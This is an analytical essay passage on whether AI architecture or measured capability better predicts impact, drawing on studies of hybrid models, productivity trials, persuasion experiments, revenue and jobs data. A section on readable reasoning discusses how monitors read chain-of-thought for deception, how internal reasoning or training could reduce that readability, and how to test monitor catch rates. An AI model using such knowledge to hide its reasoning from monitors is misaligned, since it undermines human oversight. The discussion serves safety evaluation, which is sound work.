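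The design matters more at extreme lengths. *Exact Linear Attention* (2026) cites a test with a million tokens of context in which Kimi Linear, a hybrid, took 1.84 milliseconds per output token and a model with full attention took 11.48. At those speeds, a 1,000-token reply would take about two seconds with Kimi Linear and more than eleven with the full-attention model. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that the few full-attention layers left in hybrids still take up most of the writing time when the context is long. The paper tries to reduce that time by restricting those layers' attention in a finished model, without changing its weights. It counts Gemma 4, gpt-oss and Kimi-K3 as hybrids, using a broad definition that includes models with layers that attend only to recent text. Several competing companies therefore already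 have more efficient attention, which makes it less likely to give any one of them a lasting advantage.

### Where a model can run

A device needs memory for a model's weights and for its cache, which holds what the model stores about the text so far. One billion weights at 16 bits each take about 2 gigabytes in any architecture, but the size of the cache depends heavily on the architecture. The first column of figures below comes from Bae and colleagues' one-billion-parameter models, and the second extrapolates from the first, assuming that only the full-attention layers' share of the cache grows.

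| Model | Cache at 8,000 tokens | Cache at 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, full attention | 256 MiB | 4,096 MiB |
| Transformer, mostly sliding-window attention | 63 MiB | about 780 MiB |
| Hybrid, mostly Mamba | 43 MiB | about 520 MiB |
| Mamba | 13 MiB | 13 MiB |

For a short conversation on a phone, the weights take up far more memory than any of these caches, so the owner would gain more from a smaller model than from a different design. With a long document, a full-attention transformer's cache takes up about twice as much memory as its weights. Sliding-window attention, which looks back only a fixed distance in most layers, achieves most of the memory saving without any recurrent layers. But Bae and colleagues' sliding-window model scored 48.6 on answering questions about a passage, compared with 54.7 for the full transformer, while the hybrids matched the full transformer.

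A server keeps a separate cache for each person using it, so a hospital or law firm that runs its own server gets the saving once per user. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* describes a hybrid meant to handle 128,000 tokens on a single graphics card with 22 GiB of memory. The architecture helped, but NVIDIA also compressed the model from 12 billion parameters to nine billion to make it fit. Koledoye and colleagues cite a test on consumer graphics cards in which state-space models handled 220,000 tokens within 24 gigabytes, about three times as many as transformers could.

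Running a model privately changes who can use it and who can stop them. A hospital that isn't allowed to send patient records to an outside company could still use AI, and so could a fraudster a commercial provider would have banned. The provider can't monitor a copy on someone else's machine or withdraw it after discovering a fault. But a model's size limits how far architecture can extend this freedom. The weights of the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra take about 275 gigabytes even at 4 bits each, which is too much for a phone however small the cache is.

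Smaller caches may also affect where companies build data centres. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) considers having one data centre read the user's text and send the cache to another, which writes the answer. At 32,000 tokens, the hybrid MiMo-V2-Flash produces 4.66 gigabits of cache per second, while MiniMax-M2.5, a full-attention model, produces 59.93. An ordinary connection between sites could carry the hybrid's cache much more easily. If this works at scale, a company could put part of its computing wherever electricity is available, and a government that counts chips in one building would learn less about what the company can run.

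### Learning after release

Most language models stop learning when their developers finish training them, because their weights then stay fixed. A model can use what a user explains only while the explanation remains in the text it is reading, or if the software around it saves notes and supplies them again. A model that misfiles an invoice in March may therefore repeat the mistake every month unless the correction is supplied each time, whereas an employee would usually get it right in April.

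Some architectures build a kind of learning into the network. *Mamba-3* discusses "test-time training", a family of designs in which a layer learns to recall earlier text by adjusting its internal memory with each token. Other recurrent layers do something similar, but their memory fades quickly. In a test of recalling one fact hidden in a text, the purely recurrent Mamba-3 retrieved it 95.4% of the time from 2,048 tokens, the length used in training, and 50.6% of the time from 4,096. The transformer fell from 100% to zero, perhaps because of how it marks word order, while one version of the hybrid still retrieved the fact 96.0% of the time. Since 4,096 tokens is only a few pages, none of these designs comes close to retaining a year's experience in a job.

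A system that retained what it learned in use could have quite different effects from one that didn't, even if both had the same score on the day of release. Copies in two hospitals would gradually come to behave differently, so a safety test done before release might not describe either of them six months later. If copies could share what they learned, the company with the most customers would improve its system fastest, which might make it harder for others to enter its market.

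A new architecture is only one way to keep a deployed system learning. A developer could retrain an ordinary transformer every week on its users' corrections, and a good harness can preserve a surprising amount of information, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Whether deployed systems keep learning will probably depend as much on privacy rules, retraining costs and companies' fear of unpredictable changes as on architecture.

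### Readable reasoning

Many safety researchers value the chain of thought that reasoning models write, because a person or a monitoring program can read it for signs of deception or cheating, sometimes before the system has acted. The record is imperfect, since a model can reach an answer through computation that never appears in the text, but it is much easier to check than billions of internal numbers.

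Architecture affects how much of the reasoning has to appear as text. To track the ball through a long shell game, for example, an ordinary transformer has to write down intermediate results, while a looped one, which reuses its layers, can do more of the steps internally. Two systems might therefore give the same answers at the same price while only one leaves a written record that an investigator could follow after an accident. A bank or court that must justify its decisions might refuse to use the system without that record.

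Training can also change readability. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that the readability of its models' reasoning had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. Unless the network's design changed too, the cause must lie in how OpenAI trained the model. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers could have this effect, because it gives a model no incentive to keep its working in plain English. A transformer architecture therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's reasoning will stay readable. A more direct way to check readability is to set up cases of known misbehaviour and count how many a monitor catches from the chain of thought alone.

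### Counting price as part of capability

Defenders of the capability view can reply that the definition of capability already includes price. A school could give every pupil an AI tutor that costs 20 cents an hour, but not one that costs $20, so the same teaching ability at a hundred times the price is a different capability for society. This is a good reply, and it means that differences in throughput don't count against the capability view.

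Differences in price also become less important with time. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark level falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. If the yearly factor is g, someone facing a price r times too high has to wait

log r / log g

years. A hundredfold difference amounts to a delay of two to three years. If NVIDIA's throughput figures translated fully into prices, its largest lead in the table, 5.9-fold, would be worth 9 to 13 months, and its smallest, 1.6-fold, two to four months. The price of the better design keeps falling as well, so its users may stay ahead by the same interval. Better architectures also contribute to the yearly fall, so a forecaster who adds a separate saving from architecture to the trend risks counting it twice.

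This reply only partly answers the point about which hardware a system can run on. Two systems can cost the same per task even though one runs offline on a laptop and the other depends on a provider who can refuse service. A forecaster could add "on this laptop" to the stated conditions of a capability test. The score would then reflect what the user can do, but not the provider's loss of control.

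The ability to learn after release is mostly part of capability, if the test lasts long enough to measure it. An evaluator could give two systems the same job for three months and measure how much each improves. But architecture still matters to regulators and customers who rely on a single test at release, because a system that keeps learning changes after the test, and the score no longer describes it accurately.

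Architecture still has its full effect on readability when capability is equal, because readability concerns what other people can find out about a system, not how well the system does its tasks. Counting readability as part of capability would again make the capability argument true by definition. Even so, an auditor who has measured how often monitors catch misbehaviour in a particular system may learn little more from knowing it is a transformer. Knowing the architecture is most useful for judging readability before such a test is possible, for instance when a laboratory is deciding whether to build a model that does more of its reasoning internally.

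## Randomised trials: does a more capable model change what people achieve?

If capability predicts impact, people should achieve more with a more capable model. A randomised trial can test this by randomly assigning people different models, so that any difference in results too large to be luck must come from the models. But according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), trials of AI at work usually compare workers who have access to AI with workers who don't. Such trials can show that AI helps, but not that a better model would help more.

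### Translators, consultants, analysts and managers

An economist at Yale University has run two preregistered trials that compare models. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) recruited 300 professional translators working from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated six short texts, the first without help and the other five either alone or with one of 13 LLMs, assigned at random. Experienced translators graded the results out of seven, and good grades earned a bonus, so participants had a reason to work carefully as well as quickly.

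Translators with any of the models finished about 31% faster than those working alone. Larger models helped more. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the time by 12.3%, raised the grade by 0.25 points and raised earnings per minute by 16.1%. When Merali instead fitted the logarithm of time, which gives less weight to very slow translations, the time saving per tenfold increase was about 9%.

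Slower translators gained more. Those who had taken longer than the median on the unaided text saved 21.1% of their time, or about 90 seconds per text, for each tenfold increase in compute. The faster half saved 4.9%, or about 21 seconds, which could have been chance. The same improvement in a model could therefore be worth much more to a translation agency with slower translators than to one with faster translators.

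A follow-up with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), covers more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Their tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included choosing a steel supplier, interpreting a test of a new checkout page and correcting a junior colleague's report on whether a textile company should expand to Greece. Each person worked with one of 13 models or with none. The base pay was $15, which doubled if the work was graded five or more out of seven.

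Each year of model progress cut the time taken by about 8%, and each tenfold increase in training compute cut it by 6.3%. A thousandfold increase is three tenfold increases, so if the trend continued, the share of the original time remaining would be

(1 − 0.063)³ ≈ 0.82

That is about 18% less time, so a 26-minute task would take a little over 21 minutes. Merali estimates that training compute grew about 6.1-fold a year during the period. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes almost four years.

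| | Translators | Consultants, analysts and managers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 300 | Over 500 |
| Typical task | 10 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time saved per tenfold compute | 12.3% | 6.3% |
| Time saved by a thousandfold increase, if the trend holds | 33% | 18% |
| Change in grade per tenfold compute | +0.25 out of 7 | None detectable |

The evidence for the 6.3% figure is weak. The result isn't statistically significant (p ≈ 0.31), and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% less time to 6% more. The translation trial gives much better evidence that larger models save time. However, its models covered only a little over two orders of magnitude of compute, so any estimate for a thousandfold increase is an extrapolation.

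Both trials also use compute as a proxy for capability, and the comparison of BLOOM with Phi-2 showed that it is a rough one. This would tend to weaken the measured relationship, so capability could have a larger effect on working time than the trials found for compute.

### Why the 44% is not the contribution of architecture

Merali divides the yearly gain into a part due to compute and a part due to algorithmic progress. The release date serves as a proxy for all progress together, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. In the fitted equations, each later month of release lowers the logarithm of task time by 0.0069, and each tenfold increase in compute lowers it by 0.0608. The yearly figures are then

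all progress: 12 × 0.0069 ≈ 0.083

compute: log₁₀(6.1) × 0.0608 ≈ 0.048

remainder: 0.083 − 0.048 = 0.035

Merali calls the remainder algorithmic progress. The abstract gives the split as 56% compute and 44% algorithmic progress, but the discussion gives 58% and 42%, which fits these numbers better.

The 44% is everything that compute doesn't explain, including better data, post-training, software and whatever users have learned about working with AI, so it doesn't measure the value of better architecture alone. Merali also notes that the results come from transformer-based LLMs, so the 44% can't include any change as large as the move from the LSTM to the transformer.

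The two slopes also come from different groups of people. The yearly slope includes workers without AI, whom Merali places at month zero, November 2022, while the compute slope covers only people who used AI. So part of the yearly gain probably comes from having any AI at all, which the subtraction includes in algorithmic progress. The split is even less reliable because the compute estimate is so uncertain that, within its 95% range, compute could explain none of the yearly gain or more than all of it.

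### Better models did not always mean better work

AI raised earnings by $1.58 a minute on analytical tasks, such as interpreting data or writing a report. On tasks that required several steps in other software, such as making a Gantt chart in a spreadsheet, the gain was $0.34 a minute, which could have been due to chance.

This is a problem for anyone who predicts impact from a single score, but less so for the capability view as defined here. Participants had a text chatbot with few tools, so the systems were not very capable at the multi-step tasks, and the capability view would predict small gains. An agent that could operate the spreadsheet itself might have helped much more. We can't tell from the trial, because every model had the same basic harness.

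The results for quality are harder to reconcile with the capability view. Merali had graders mark the models' unedited answers to the analytical tasks. Each tenfold increase in compute raised these grades by 0.51 points, and the best models averaged more than 6 out of 7. People working alone averaged 3.52, while those working with AI averaged about 4.35, whether they had a small early model or one of the best.

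Participants improved the weakest models' drafts, which would have scored between 3.3 and 3.7 unedited, but made the strongest models' drafts worse. Merali suggests that people can only improve work that is not much better than their own. Participants had a reason to leave a good draft alone, since a grade of five doubled their pay. Perhaps they couldn't tell how good the draft was, or rewrote it because they feared that graders would reject work that looked machine-made.

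A firm that switched to the best model might see no improvement in quality if it kept the same editing process, but a large improvement if it stopped editing. A forecaster would need to know how each firm uses the model, and knowing the model's architecture would not help. But this pattern isn't universal, since the translators' grades did rise with model size.

Merali goes on to estimate that AI could raise American productivity by about 20% over ten years. The estimate multiplies the share of tasks exposed to AI (19.9%), labour's share of costs (57%) and an average productivity gain of 175%. That last figure combines an 81% rise in earnings per minute from using AI with five years of 8% time savings:

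1.81 / 0.92⁵ − 1 ≈ 1.75

The 81% looks too high because it is the gain, adjusted for profession and task, divided by the earnings of one reference group. The plain averages in Merali's tables are $0.98 a minute without AI and about $1.47 with it, a rise of 50%. Using 50% in the same formula gives an estimate of about 14%. Average working time fell by only about two minutes, which could have been chance, so a few people who finished very quickly probably account for much of even the 50% rise.

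### Changing people's minds

Persuasion is useful for comparing models because researchers can measure the same outcome, a change of opinion, for each one. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) used 24 models to write 720 short messages about ten American political issues. The researchers then surveyed 25,982 people, some of whom had read a message. Larger models were more persuasive, but each tenfold increase in parameters added the same amount, about 2.9 percentage points of agreement. Two of the best commercial models of the time, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with seven billion parameters.

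A law of this form has no ceiling, although each further gain requires a model ten times larger. Hackenburg and colleagues still expected a ceiling, because larger models lost most of their advantage once the researchers accounted for whether a model wrote coherently and kept to its assigned position. The best models already did both perfectly, so there seemed to be little left to gain from making models larger.

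That prediction concerned single written messages, and conversations gave a different result. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single message. A tenfold increase in training compute added 1.59 points across all the models, and 1.83 points among open models with identical post-training. Other changes often made as much difference or more:

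| Change | Added persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training compute | 1.59 |
| Adapting the argument to the person | 0.43 |
| Instructing the model to give facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Using another model to choose the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.32 |
| Newer post-training for GPT-4o | 3.50 |

The last row compares the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which Hackenburg and colleagues treat as differing only in post-training. The newer version was more persuasive. Based on how persuasiveness rose with compute in their study, achieving the same gain through scale would take roughly 80 to 160 times as much compute. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which probably used several times as much compute.

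A persuasive model doesn't have to be expensive either. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, moved opinions by about 6 points on its own. When a second model chose the best of at least 12 replies at each turn, the effect rose to about 9 points, roughly matching the older GPT-4o. A political group with a modest budget could do something similar. A direct test of persuasion would have revealed this risk, which anyone judging by Llama's size or general knowledge scores would have underestimated.

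Persuasion scores leave out some of the effects on society. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. Two campaigns could win over equally many voters while one spread far more false information. The drop in accuracy apparently came from a change in post-training, and a fact-checker could measure it without knowing anything about the network.

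### Debaters, canvassers and the speed of writing

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with elite debaters and professional canvassers in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In text chats about British policy, AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters, four of whom were world champions, and 5.9 points further than the canvassers. When participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity.

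Much of the advantage came from the amount of text the AI could produce. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to roughly human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. Checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The experiment changed speed and length together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

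This is unusually direct evidence that an AI system's speed, which depends partly on its architecture, can change its effect on people. But the models in the trial already answered faster than anyone could read, so a hybrid that wrote six times as fast would probably persuade an individual reader no better, though it would make persuading millions of people cheaper.

The effects also faded. Among people who answered again in September 2026, usually about ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. Participants were paid, and the political conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. An election forecast would need to account for how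 many voters would talk to a political chatbot for that long, and how often.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Models have done better than experts on some written tests of laboratory biology, which raises the worry that they could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether models that score well on such tests also help novices do laboratory work. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the steps of producing a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

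Only 5.2% of the group with LLMs completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.759). The LLM group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), though that difference fell just short of significance. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models could give clear instructions for growing cells, but they often got genetic sequences and materials wrong in the cloning task.

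These percentages represent four people and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a useful benefit. A later analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data fit anything from some harm to a substantial benefit, though probably not a tenfold increase in success.

The trial shows that high scores on written biology tests were a poor guide to practical success in mid-2025. Written tests don't measure whether someone can notice a contaminated dish or handle a pipette properly, or whether a novice knows what to ask. The trial ended in August 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so its results are no reason to be reassured about current systems. It also can't show whether a better model would have helped more, because it had only two groups, both with internet access, and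 the LLM group could switch freely between models.

### None of these trials compared architectures

None of these trials randomly assigned people to systems with different architectures. The open models in the 2024 persuasion study were all transformers, and Hackenburg and colleagues compared models within the same family where they could, to isolate the effect of size. Companies don't publish full designs for many of the commercial models, so outsiders can't separate the effects of architecture and training in those results. Merali mentions earlier research on translators who used machine-translation tools with different architectures, but those tools also differed in quality, so simply comparing them would not isolate the effect of architecture.

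The trials therefore test only the link from capability to impact. They support that link for translation speed and persuasion, but show that it can fail when people edit a model's work. They can't show that architecture makes no further difference once capability is fixed, because that would require comparing systems with equal capability and different designs.

Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid would be good candidates for such a trial, but a trial of working speed would have to be enormous. The hybrid's advantage at equal loss is worth only about 1.5 times as much compute. If Merali's 6.3% per tenfold increase applied, that advantage would save

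1 − 0.937^(log₁₀ 1.5) ≈ 1.1%

of a worker's time, or about 17 seconds on a 26-minute task. The standard errors in Merali's tables imply that individual times varied with a standard deviation of about 20 minutes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 17-second difference, a researcher would need more than 100,000 workers.

A more practical trial would compare how readable the two systems' reasoning is. Researchers could plant errors in both systems' work and count how many of those errors auditors find by reading what each system wrote.

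## Records from deployed systems: revenue, adoption and jobs

Randomised trials of AI follow people for minutes or weeks. Company revenues, business surveys and payroll records cover years of ordinary use, so they can show effects that a trial would miss. But nobody assigns firms to models at random, so other changes over the same years might explain the results.

### Revenue and the Epoch index

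In August 2026, Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, linked revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They found that the leading AI developer's annualised revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index. If E is the index value and R is revenue, then

R₂ = R₁ × 10^((E₂ − E₁)/15)

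Each point adds about 17% to revenue, so four and a half points double it. At 14 points a year, revenue would grow 8.6-fold annually, and at 15 points it would grow tenfold.

OpenAI and Anthropic have had models of similar capability, but their revenues have grown at different speeds. The best score on the index rose 11.3 points between o1 in December 2024 and Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, which under the formula should have multiplied revenue by 5.7. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose a little more than threefold, from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief. The AI Futures Project says Anthropic's has grown tenfold a year for several years, so the formula overestimated OpenAI's growth and underestimated Anthropic's.

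None of these figures is audited. An annualised figure typically multiplies a recent month's revenue by 12, which makes a fast-growing company look larger than its yearly accounts would. The 2026 figures are even less reliable. Reuters reported, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Press reports put OpenAI just above $40 billion in mid-August, and Axios's unnamed sources put it near $70 billion in late September. OpenAI's revenue may have grown by about 70% in seven weeks, or the reports may have counted different things.

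The relation can't continue for long at this pace. Starting from $65 billion, two more years would take one company's revenue to between $4.8 trillion and $6.5 trillion, roughly 15% to 20% of American GDP. Lifland and colleagues expect a slowdown and use growth of five- to sevenfold a year as their median for the present. If the index rises 15 points a year, a tenfold rise in revenue would then take about 18 to 21 points instead of 15. They also note that revenue depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers, neither of which is in the formula.

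It is also hard to tell whether capability caused the growth. The index has risen fairly steadily since 2024, so a formula that used only the calendar date would fit the recent figures almost as well. Revenue also contributes to capability, because it pays for the computers that train the next model. A year in which capability stalled while sales teams kept working would help to separate these explanations, but there hasn't been one. The forecasters still have a good reason to use capability rather than the date, since it lets them predict slower growth if companies build fewer data centres.

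This record can't be used to test the effect of architecture because, as far as outsiders know, nearly all the systems that earned the money were transformers or close relatives of them, so there is no comparable series for a different design. The index values used in the formula may also change. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the organisation moved the index to a new statistical method in November 2026, after Lifland and colleagues had fitted the formula.

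### Firms that use AI and firms that profit from it

Other measures have moved much more slowly. The share of American firms telling the US Census Bureau that they use AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. Over roughly the same period, the best index score rose by about seven points, and the revenue formula predicts that revenue would almost triple with a rise of that size. If revenue grew anywhere near that fast, most of the increase must have come from customers who were already paying, from consumers, or from abroad.

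In McKinsey's 2026 survey, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37%, even though the share of large companies using AI agents widely rose from 27% to 40% in a year.

Both surveys use a yes-or-no question, however. A bank that used AI to draft a few emails in 2025 and to write most of its software in 2026 would answer "yes" both times. The figure could therefore stay at 37% even if profits grew at the firms that already had some. The flat figure is still evidence against the idea that better models quickly make unprofitable projects profitable across the economy.

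### Writing code and releasing software

The most detailed record of how AI capability turns into output comes from programming. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, because developers who seem not to use AI now may be using it privately.

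They compared three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types. Interactive agents write and edit code alongside the programmer, and autonomous agents work on a task alone. A "commit" is a saved bundle of related changes, a "pull request" is a request for colleagues to review changes and merge them, and a "release" is a packaged version for users. The table gives the percentage increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

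| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 66% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured | 31% |

The comparison between commits and releases is slightly unfair, because autonomous agents could not make releases themselves and any indirect help they gave is not counted. Leaving the agents out of both rows still gives 145% more commits and only 31% more releases.

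Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage combines what arrives from the stage before with human work, such as reviewing and testing. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for a reviewer's time. If human effort stays the same and A times as much arrives from the previous stage, a standard version of this formula multiplies the stage's output by

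(0.75 A^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The 0.75 is the estimated weight on the previous stage's output, and the exponent −3 is (σ − 1)/σ. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Substituting 3.28 for A gives 1.54 times as many files changed, close to the measured 1.51. Repeating the calculation for commits, pull requests, projects and then releases, using each result as the next value of A, gives 1.09 times as many releases, compared with 1.10 in the data.

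The formula also implies that even an infinite A would raise the number of files by only 59%, and releases by less than 10%. A tool that only wrote code could therefore add little finished software. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, which suggests that they also help at later stages. But Demirer and colleagues chose two parameters to fit only five points, and they call the model highly stylised, so these limits are illustrative rather than measured.

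A forecaster who relied on the rise in commits would have overestimated the effect on releases about sixfold, and one who relied on lines of code, more than fiftyfold. The error comes partly from measuring the wrong capability. Taking a product from an idea to a tested release is a different capability from writing code, and a test of it might have given a much better forecast.

The same study has some of the best evidence that a more capable model changes what people produce. Demirer and colleagues separately analysed developers who adopted Anthropic's Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. The tool's effect on their commits fell and then levelled off while Anthropic's best models were Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and it rose sharply when Opus 4.5 arrived. The model behind GitHub's autocomplete hardly changed, and its early users in 2022 had no such later rise. Learning to use the tool can't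 easily explain a jump at that moment, but improvements to Claude Code's harness might explain part of it, since Anthropic could update the software and the model together.

People may adopt a new tool when they are about to start a busy period. To check this, the researchers ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect, but commits rose 23% after people adopted Docker, which packages software so that it runs on any machine. Even if busy periods caused all of that rise, they would explain only a small part of the 109% rise for interactive agents.

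The number of new apps can grow without people using new apps more. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, and new Chrome extensions more than doubled from their 2023 level. In both stores, total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise. On the iPhone, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be worse, or people may not have found them yet. Neither explanation would apply much to software that companies write for themselves, which app stores don't record.

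A different way of counting gives a smaller effect. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) describes a classifier used to find AI-written functions in over 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. It estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States and that this has raised quarterly code contributions by 3.6%. The 3.6% is an average over all developers, including those who use AI little or not at all, so it doesn't contradict the much larger gains among adopters. It may be the more useful figure for forecasting the whole industry's output.

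### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from American payroll records studied by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen behind that of their peers since late 2022. In their August 2026 update, they put the gap at 19% but found no widespread displacement of workers.

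Economists disagree about what caused the fall in junior jobs. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, so they might have cut back on junior staff even without AI. The timing also fits a capability explanation poorly, because the chatbots of late 2022 could not do a junior programmer's job. A fall that began then needs another cause, at least at first. Employers might have stopped hiring because they expected AI to improve, but then their expectations would have caused the fall before the capability existed.

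Some evidence suggests that AI has slowed the growth of programming jobs. The number of American programmers has kept growing since ChatGPT appeared, but by about three percentage points a year less than before. The slowdown remains after accounting for how the industries that employ programmers have fared, so a general slump in technology companies would not explain it. But this doesn't show that AI did the work that additional programmers would have done.

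A better test would compare employers with similar finances that gained access to a much better model at different times. If junior hiring fell soon after each employer gained access, the case for capability would be much stronger. National payroll trends don't allow this comparison because every employer could buy the new models at about the same time.

### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives a general reason to expect slow effects. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. Four things have to happen, each with its own speed limit: researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt to them. For a World Bank conference, Narayanan illustrated the stages with programming, where LLMs are the method, a code editor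 with AI is the product, and people making simple apps for themselves are early adopters. The last stage might be highly personalised software for everyone.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) implies that neither architecture nor capability is a good guide to the timing of AI's effects. They write that their argument is "not specific to large language models", and they reject the common reading that they expect capabilities to stall. They expect impacts to be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing quickly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view.

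Their evidence is strongest for decisions with serious consequences. In earlier work, they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, and none used transformers. One reason is safety. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, had done well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

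The records also show that people don't always use the systems they have access to. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. GPT-5 then raised that share sharply by choosing the model automatically. Thinking models already existed, so the increase came from a change to the product rather than from making a more capable model available.

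The same distinction applies at work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If AI makes those hours 25% more productive, labour productivity rises by

0.25 × 0.5% ≈ 0.13% to 0.25 × 3.5% ≈ 0.88%

which is the range they report. These figures are now old, and the growth in AI revenue suggests that use has risen a great deal since.

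Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that even self-improving AI could remove the main obstacles, because those lie outside the technology. American air traffic control still relies on equipment designed in the middle of the last century, although everyone involved knows the consequences of the delay. In law, AI may help both sides write longer arguments without benefiting the courts. They conclude that governments should focus on how people use AI and on resilience, the ability to cope with harms nobody predicted.

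Much of this is persuasive, and the programming data fit it well. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe the core of their view as almost tautological: AI has effects only when people use it, and people and institutions take time to change. That is hard to deny, but its weakness as a forecast is that it gives no timescale, so a particular change could take two years or twenty.

### Fast adopters and effects that need few users

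AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious institutions, and that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace of adoption. A hospital needs meetings, a contract and staff training before it can use a sepsis predictor, but a doctor can open ChatGPT on a phone. The article cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

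Narayanan and Kapoor answer such figures with an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but many of them for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The gap between 12% and 76% is so large that it must come from different questions or different doctors, and it shows that the word "use" means little by itself. A forecaster would learn more from how often doctors change a treatment because of a chatbot's suggestion.

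The critics' better argument is that a few adopters may matter more than all the others. The AI Futures Project names AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation, know the technology well and can use a new model before anyone else. If AI speeds up their research, better systems could arrive sooner even if work in most offices hasn't changed.

Some evidence supports this, though it relies heavily on employees' reports. In surveys at Anthropic, the estimated speed-up in coding rose from 1.25-fold with one model to fourfold with another about seven months later. The earlier figure came from heavy users of Claude Code, so the two groups may not be comparable. The AI Futures Project thinks employees probably overestimate the gain, and Kokotajlo's own median estimate is twofold. A METR study found speed-ups of only 1.04- to 1.2-fold, but METR thought this was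 too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. As the GitHub data show, faster coding also need not mean an equal speed-up in the work the code is for.

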